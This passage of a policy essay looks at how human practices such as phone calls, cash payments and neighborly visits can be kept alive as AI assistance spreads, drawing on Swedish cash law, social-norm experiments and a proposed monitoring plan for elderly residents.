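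The easiest measure is to correct a false belief about other people's opinions. The best evidence that this can change behavior comes from a study unrelated to AI. *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh. Most privately thought women should be free to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure, and 32% of this group signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. Several months later, the informed men's wives were also more likely to have applied for a job outside the home.

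If buyers privately don't mind phone calls but think other buyers do, Marketplace could publish how many buyers actually mind them. This won't work if buyers really do dislike calls.

A campaign can weaken a practice by publicizing how few people keep it up. In a 2007 experiment by Wesley Schultz and colleagues, Californian households that learned they used less electricity than their neighbors began using more. Adding a smiley face to show approval of their low use prevented the increase. A campaign to save phone calls should therefore avoid announcing that 80% of sellers have stopped calling.

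The figure also has to be relevant to the claim. Jackson (2026), in *Using Gen-AI in internal communications*, urges university leaders to stop using AI for messages to staff because "no one wants you to use it." He cites a Pew survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. But someone can worry about AI in general and not mind an AI-written memo about parking. Experiments on managers' emails support Jackson's advice better than the survey does.

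### Setting occasions without AI

People can also agree on times when nobody uses AI. Omar's team could discuss ten cases every Monday before anyone opens the summaries. An agreed time makes it easier to ask for help, and nobody has to be the only person who insists on working unaided.

The evidence for this is thin and mostly about phones. Ryan Dwyer, Kostadin Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn (2018) had over 300 people share a café meal with friends or family, with their phones either on the table or put away. Those with phones on the table felt more distracted and enjoyed the meal slightly less. The experiment didn't test whether a phone-free meal changes what people do afterwards.

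Such occasions are easy to cancel in a busy week, and the people who attend may be people who would have talked anyway. The Indian village study suggests choosing occasions that bring together people who wouldn't otherwise arrange to meet. A weekly lunch for a whole street would probably do more for isolated residents than a dinner among friends.

### Regular practice, and how it becomes a ritual

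Practicing without the system takes working time, about seven extra hours a month for Omar in the earlier example. The practice maintains a skill only if it includes the hard parts. If Omar's practice cases are all obvious scams, he can complete his quota for years and still be unprepared when the filter fails.

Something similar may be happening to cash in Denmark. B.T.'s *Andelen af danskere med kontanter derhjemme stiger* (2026) cites Danish central bank figures showing that more than 40% of Danes had over 1,000 kroner in cash at home in 2025, up from 33% in 2023. Of those people, 69% regarded it as an emergency reserve. But cash fell from 11% to 9% of in-person payments over the same period. Cash kept at home is useful in an outage only if shops accept it, have change and can sell goods while their computers are down.

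The way to address this problem is to test the whole practice under realistic conditions. A town could ask a few shops to switch off their terminals and sell groceries for cash for an hour. If people keep failing, they need to practice differently, because more of the same probably won't help.

### Why Sweden decided to protect cash

Guaranteeing a route that works without the dominant system costs more, because someone has to maintain it even when few people use it. Sweden has tried this with cash, which people there have mostly stopped using but many want to keep available. The problem is similar, although it doesn't involve AI.

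In a Swedish central bank survey of 2,008 people in September 2025, 5% had used cash for their last purchase in a shop, down from 10% in 2023 and 40% fifteen years earlier. The Riksbank's *Payments Report 2026* (2026) also found that almost half disliked the decline. Seven in ten households thought they could manage without cash, and about a third of people who had wanted to pay with cash had found a shop that wouldn't accept it.

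The decline of cash looks much more like extinction than stigma. In a 2024 survey by the cash machine operator Bankomat, 83% of respondents wanted cash to remain an option. But as fewer customers use it, each cash payment costs a shop more to handle. When cash falls from 40% of purchases to 5%, a fixed cost such as a monthly pickup by a security van is spread over one-eighth as many payments. Some shops then stop taking cash, which gives customers less reason to carry it.

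Erik Thedéen, the governor of Sweden's central bank, wants people to be able to pay for food, healthcare and medicine both digitally and with cash. In FStech's *Sweden’s central bank backs cash obligation for sale of essential goods*, he points to cyberattacks and the big power outages in southern Europe.

The government gave similar reasons in its March bill, *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* (Regeringen, 2026). Some people can't use digital payments, and someone who needs help with shopping can hand banknotes to a helper. The government also argued that a payment method meant for emergencies has to work in normal times. The financial regulator disagreed with the bill, partly because it thought people who depend on cash would benefit more from digital tools they could use.

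### What Sweden has done, and what it achieved

Since January 2021, Sweden's six largest banks have had to ensure that no more than 0.3% of the population lives over 25 kilometers by road from a place to withdraw cash. A similar rule covers places for businesses to deposit their takings. In 2025 and early 2026, the central bank opened two new cash-handling offices. It also advises people to keep SEK 1,000 (about €90) at home and to have two cards from different networks (Thedéen and Ritola, 2026, *Measures needed to reduce vulnerability and increase inclusion in the payments market*).

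In October 2025, the central bank and payment companies agreed to enable offline card payments for food, medicine and fuel, with a target date of July 1, 2026. They want these payments to work through disruptions of up to seven days. Offline card payments may be more useful than cash in an outage, because nearly everyone already carries a card.

On the same date, a new law began requiring grocery stores and pharmacies with staffed checkouts to accept cash. They don't have to take more than 25 coins or payments above roughly SEK 5,900. A shop is exempt if it can't keep its staff safe or if the cost of handling cash would force it to close, and it can refuse an individual payment for a good reason. The law also extends the banks' duties to cover consumers' cash deposits and change for businesses. According to the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*, parliament has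 also asked the government to investigate whether some public services should have to accept cash.

The 2021 rule succeeded by its own measure, as the share of people living more than 25 kilometers from a withdrawal point fell from 0.25% in 2023 to 0.21% in 2025. But the number of withdrawal points fell by about 20% between 2020 and 2025, and cash use continued to decline. The decline might have been faster without the rule, but these figures are not enough to tell.

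The rule also allowed very poor service in 2025. Bankomat took over its own cash transports that year, and between May and September up to 30% of its machines were out of order at times. In some counties only one or a few still worked. The banks still met the legal target throughout, largely because ICA supermarkets counted as withdrawal points, as the Riksbank explains. But only customers of two banks can withdraw money at ICA's tills, and only if a shop thinks it has enough cash. The authority that supervises the rule calculated that the banks could close 838 cash machines in Sweden's three largest cities without breaking it.

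The duty on shops to take cash is too new to judge by its results. Before the bill passed, the Council on Legislation, which reviews draft laws, called this part unnecessary and ineffective. A trade survey had found that 97% of grocers already took cash, and the duty came without supervision, penalties or a right for customers to sue. Regeringen (the government) replied that waiting until shops had stopped taking cash would make bringing it back more expensive. That is a good argument for acting early but a weaker one for leaving out supervision, since the government can't act on early refusals if nobody is counting them.

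Staunstrup (2026) reports in *Ny lag att ta emot kontanter, men butiker nobbar redan sedlar* that some shops refused cash within a month of the law taking effect. One was a Coop store that had been robbed repeatedly, the kind of case the exemptions are for. SRF's *Läden in Schweden müssen wieder Bargeld annehmen* mentions other shops that had said beforehand they wouldn't comply.

Following the official advice has also become more expensive for some people. *Kontantuttag kostar pengar* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that one company began charging for withdrawals at its several hundred machines on May 29, 2026. Withdrawals from Bankomat's machines are still free. Businesses have difficulties with cash too. In a survey by Företagarna, a Swedish business association, 39% said handling it caused them problems.

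Sweden has so far done better at preserving the option of paying with cash than at preserving the habit. Finance Sweden, which represents the banks, warned that people who can pay cash in more shops won't necessarily do so. A working cash option may be enough to include people who can't pay digitally, but if the aim is to keep the country running in a crisis, someone has to use cash regularly, or at least rehearse using it.

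### Rights to a human or offline route

A few laws protect offline or human service more generally. In June 2023, about 94% of voters in the Swiss canton of Geneva approved a constitutional right to "digital integrity", which includes a right to an offline life. More than 90% of voters in Neuchâtel approved a similar right in November 2024. The idea is popular with voters, but the broad wording doesn't specify which counters have to stay open or for how long. A cantonal constitution also mainly binds public authorities, so it probably wouldn't help Dana with Marketplace.

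The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, is narrower and more concrete. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person has a right to human intervention and to contest the result. A seller who lost her income through an automated suspension might be able to use these rights, but they wouldn't entitle her to negotiate with buyers who only accept messages from agents.

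With all these rights, the guaranteed route may be slow and second-rate. A company can satisfy a rule by employing one person to answer the phone, even if callers wait two hours and that person has no power to change anything. Customers then give up, and the company cites the low number of calls as evidence that nobody wants the service. Sweden's access target shows how a route can officially exist even though many people can't use it.

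The best reply is to set standards for the outcomes of people who use the route. A regulator could have testers make the same request through the AI channel and the human one, then compare how long each took and how often it succeeded. Suppose 90% of testers solve a billing problem through the AI channel in five minutes, and 85% solve it by phone in 20 minutes. The phone is slower but still a real alternative, which it wouldn't be if only 40% succeeded. Testers should include people who can't use the AI channel at all, because they may have problems that a standard request wouldn't reveal.

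Requiring equal speed would usually be unreasonable, since people take longer than software. The regulator should also decide who pays. If callers pay the full cost, the route may become a luxury. If everyone pays, the cost per person is small, but some will resent subsidizing a habit they don't share.

### Company bans and other collective limits

Collective limits restrict everyone in a group, so they take away the most convenience and freedom. They make most sense where people use AI mainly to keep up with each other, which may be why many parents would support a ban on AI for schoolwork. A family that gives up AI alone puts its child at a disadvantage, which a school-wide limit avoids. Employers can most easily limit their own demands, since lowering an AI-use target restricts nobody.

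Some companies have gone further. In November 2026, Business Insider reported that the chief executive of a tech recruiting company had banned AI-written messages for internal communication because employees were sending her so many on Slack. Tangermann describes this case and another, in which a chief executive had threatened to fire the next person who sent unedited ChatGPT text. Neither anecdote comes with evidence on whether communication improved, but both fit the experiments, in which people mostly disapprove of those who use AI.

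A ban on AI-written messages is hard to enforce, because recipients rarely suspect AI in an ordinary message and even a good detector sometimes mistakes human writing for AI output. If the complaint is about long, empty messages, a narrower rule might solve much of the problem. A manager can ask for short messages and expect senders to be able to explain everything in them. This rules out pasting in unread text but still lets people use AI to fix their grammar.

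Rules can also weaken the motive they are supposed to protect. When a manager writes a thank-you note herself although AI would have been easier, the note shows that she was willing to take some trouble. If AI is banned, she has no choice, so the note is weaker evidence of that. She may also start to think of unaided writing as something she does for the compliance department. As with the fine in Haifa, the motive might not return when the rule ends.

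This risk depends partly on who makes the rule. In *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non-deterrent* (2006), Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld had people play a game where they could contribute to a common pot. A penalty too small to deter selfish players did little to raise contributions when the experimenters imposed it, but contributions were much higher when the group had voted for it. People seem to have taken the vote as a sign that others would cooperate. Groups that vote for a rule may also already be more cooperative, which would explain part of the difference.

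A team could vote on a limit on AI-written messages, try it for three months and then suspend it for a month. If people go back to sending AI text the day the limit is suspended, it was restraining them without changing what they wanted. It might still be worthwhile if they were using AI to keep up with one another. If they write less unaided text than they did before the limit, the limit may have done harm.

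### People who need the assistance

AI assistance makes it possible for some people to take part. An employee with dyslexia may use it to write to colleagues without embarrassment, and a person who can't speak may use it to turn a few typed words into a sentence fast enough for conversation. Someone working in a second language may have excellent judgment but write awkwardly. A ban on AI-written messages would silence some of these people and make others look less competent than they are. If an employer enforced the ban with an unreliable detector, second-language writers could be accused of breaking it even when they complied.

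A workplace that restricts AI could exempt disabled employees and second-language writers, and disability law often requires employers to make reasonable adjustments. But if only disabled employees may use AI, anyone who openly uses it reveals a disability. Second-language writers usually have no diagnosis to justify an exemption. Both groups would also stand out in a workplace where people already think less of AI users.

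It is usually better to let everyone use the kinds of help some people need, such as translation, dictation, spelling correction and reading aloud, without asking why. The rule can restrict only what would defeat its purpose. Omar's practice cases should hide the filter's verdict, but they can still allow a screen reader. A rule about apologies could be that people decide for themselves what they are sorry for and word it however they like.

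This will let some people do more with AI than the rule intends, since translation can easily become a complete rewrite. That is acceptable for everyday messages. When an employer has to know what people can do unaided, as with Omar, it can test them under supervision.

A practice can survive without everyone keeping it up. A town needs enough people who can knock on doors, and a resident who can't may still organize the list of addresses with an AI system's help. Protecting only the assisted route or only the unassisted one would exclude some people. An old man who can't manage an app may need cash and a human on the phone, while his deaf neighbor may find the phone useless and prefer AI captions.

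### Whether people who abstain on principle help

Some people refuse to use AI on principle, perhaps because they object to how companies train it or fear for people's jobs. They can keep a practice going by doing it with each other. If 50 sellers in Dana's town agreed to answer each other's calls, calling would still be worthwhile for them no matter how many others switched to agents.

Principled refusal can also annoy people. Julia Minson and Benoît Monin found in *Do-Gooder Derogation* (2012) that 47% of participants volunteered negative words when asked what they associated with vegetarians. Participants also rated vegetarians less favorably after imagining how vegetarians would judge meat eaters. If people think someone who avoids AI looks down on them, they may call her self-righteous or eccentric, which would be a kind of non-use penalty. None of the AI experiments covered here tested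 this.

Sweden's Kontantupproret ("cash uprising") shows how an organized group might avoid it. Its chairman, Björn Eriksson, wants the state to guarantee that people can pay cash for things like healthcare visits, vehicle inspections and passport fees, according to Staunstrup. Parliament's finance committee agreed unanimously that the government should look into a broader duty. The campaign may not have caused this, because worries about war and cyberattacks were also reasons to protect cash. But a group that asks shops to keep accepting cash doesn't imply that card users are doing anything wrong.

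An organized minority will probably help a practice most when it asks for an option that many other people would like to have as a fallback. The group is more likely to make the practice look eccentric if only its members still do it and they present it as proof of their virtue. An inexpensive way to test this is to show people a description of someone who phones sellers, vary whether she gives a practical reason, a moral reason or no reason, and ask what they think of her.

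### A monitoring plan for visits to elderly neighbors

Suppose the town is about to introduce an AI system that phones every resident over 75 who signs up, once a day, and alerts someone if they don't answer. The system could save lives, and it could also lead neighbors to stop visiting. The town should start recording at least six months before the first call, because it can't reconstruct a baseline afterwards. It needs to know:

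1. how many residents over 75 had a visit in the past week from someone outside their household, including residents who won't sign up;
2. whom they would ask for help at night, and whether that person has a key;
3. whether neighbors think dropping in is welcome, and whether they think others find it intrusive;
4. how many of 100 people on a list volunteers can reach within four hours, without phones or AI.

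It should ask the same questions in a similar town that isn't getting the system, at the same time of year, since people visit less in bad weather.

The surveys have to be large enough to detect a worrying change. If 60% of residents had a visit at the start, surveys of about 400 people each, before and after, would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. Comparing that change with the change in the other town takes about 800 people in each of the four surveys. A small town won't have that many residents over 75, so it could survey jointly with neighboring towns, follow the same people over time or rely more on the four-hour drill.

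The town should also decide in advance which results would make it act. It might choose a fall of ten percentage points relative to the other town in two surveys in a row, or a single drill that reaches fewer than 90 of the 100 people. Its response depends on what else has changed.

| What the town observes | Likely explanation | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Visits fall only among people who get the calls, and volunteers still reach nearly everyone in the drill | The calls have replaced routine visits | Continue the drills; no campaign |
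| Visits also fall among people who don't get the calls | Neighbors meet less often in general | A weekly lunch or another shared occasion |
| Residents welcome visits, but neighbors think they don't | A misread norm | Publish what residents said |
| Volunteers don't know where people live or who needs help | Lost contacts and local knowledge | More frequent drills, with volunteers visiting the same people each time |
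| Neighbors know someone needs help but say it is the system's job | Crowding out | Ask for visits in person, and have the system leave some checks to neighbors |

If neither the survey results nor the drill results get worse, the town should leave people alone. A campaign to save a healthy practice wastes money and could make visiting feel like an official duty.

The town also needs a rule for when to stop. It could review the program every two years and end it if a paid service reaches everyone in the same drill, including during a power cut, and if residents say they don't miss the visits for other reasons. The town should replace any measure that has made no difference after two years, even if the practice still deserves protection. Because relationships can take years to rebuild, the town should withdraw support from one district first and repeat the survey and drill there a year later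 before withdrawing it elsewhere.
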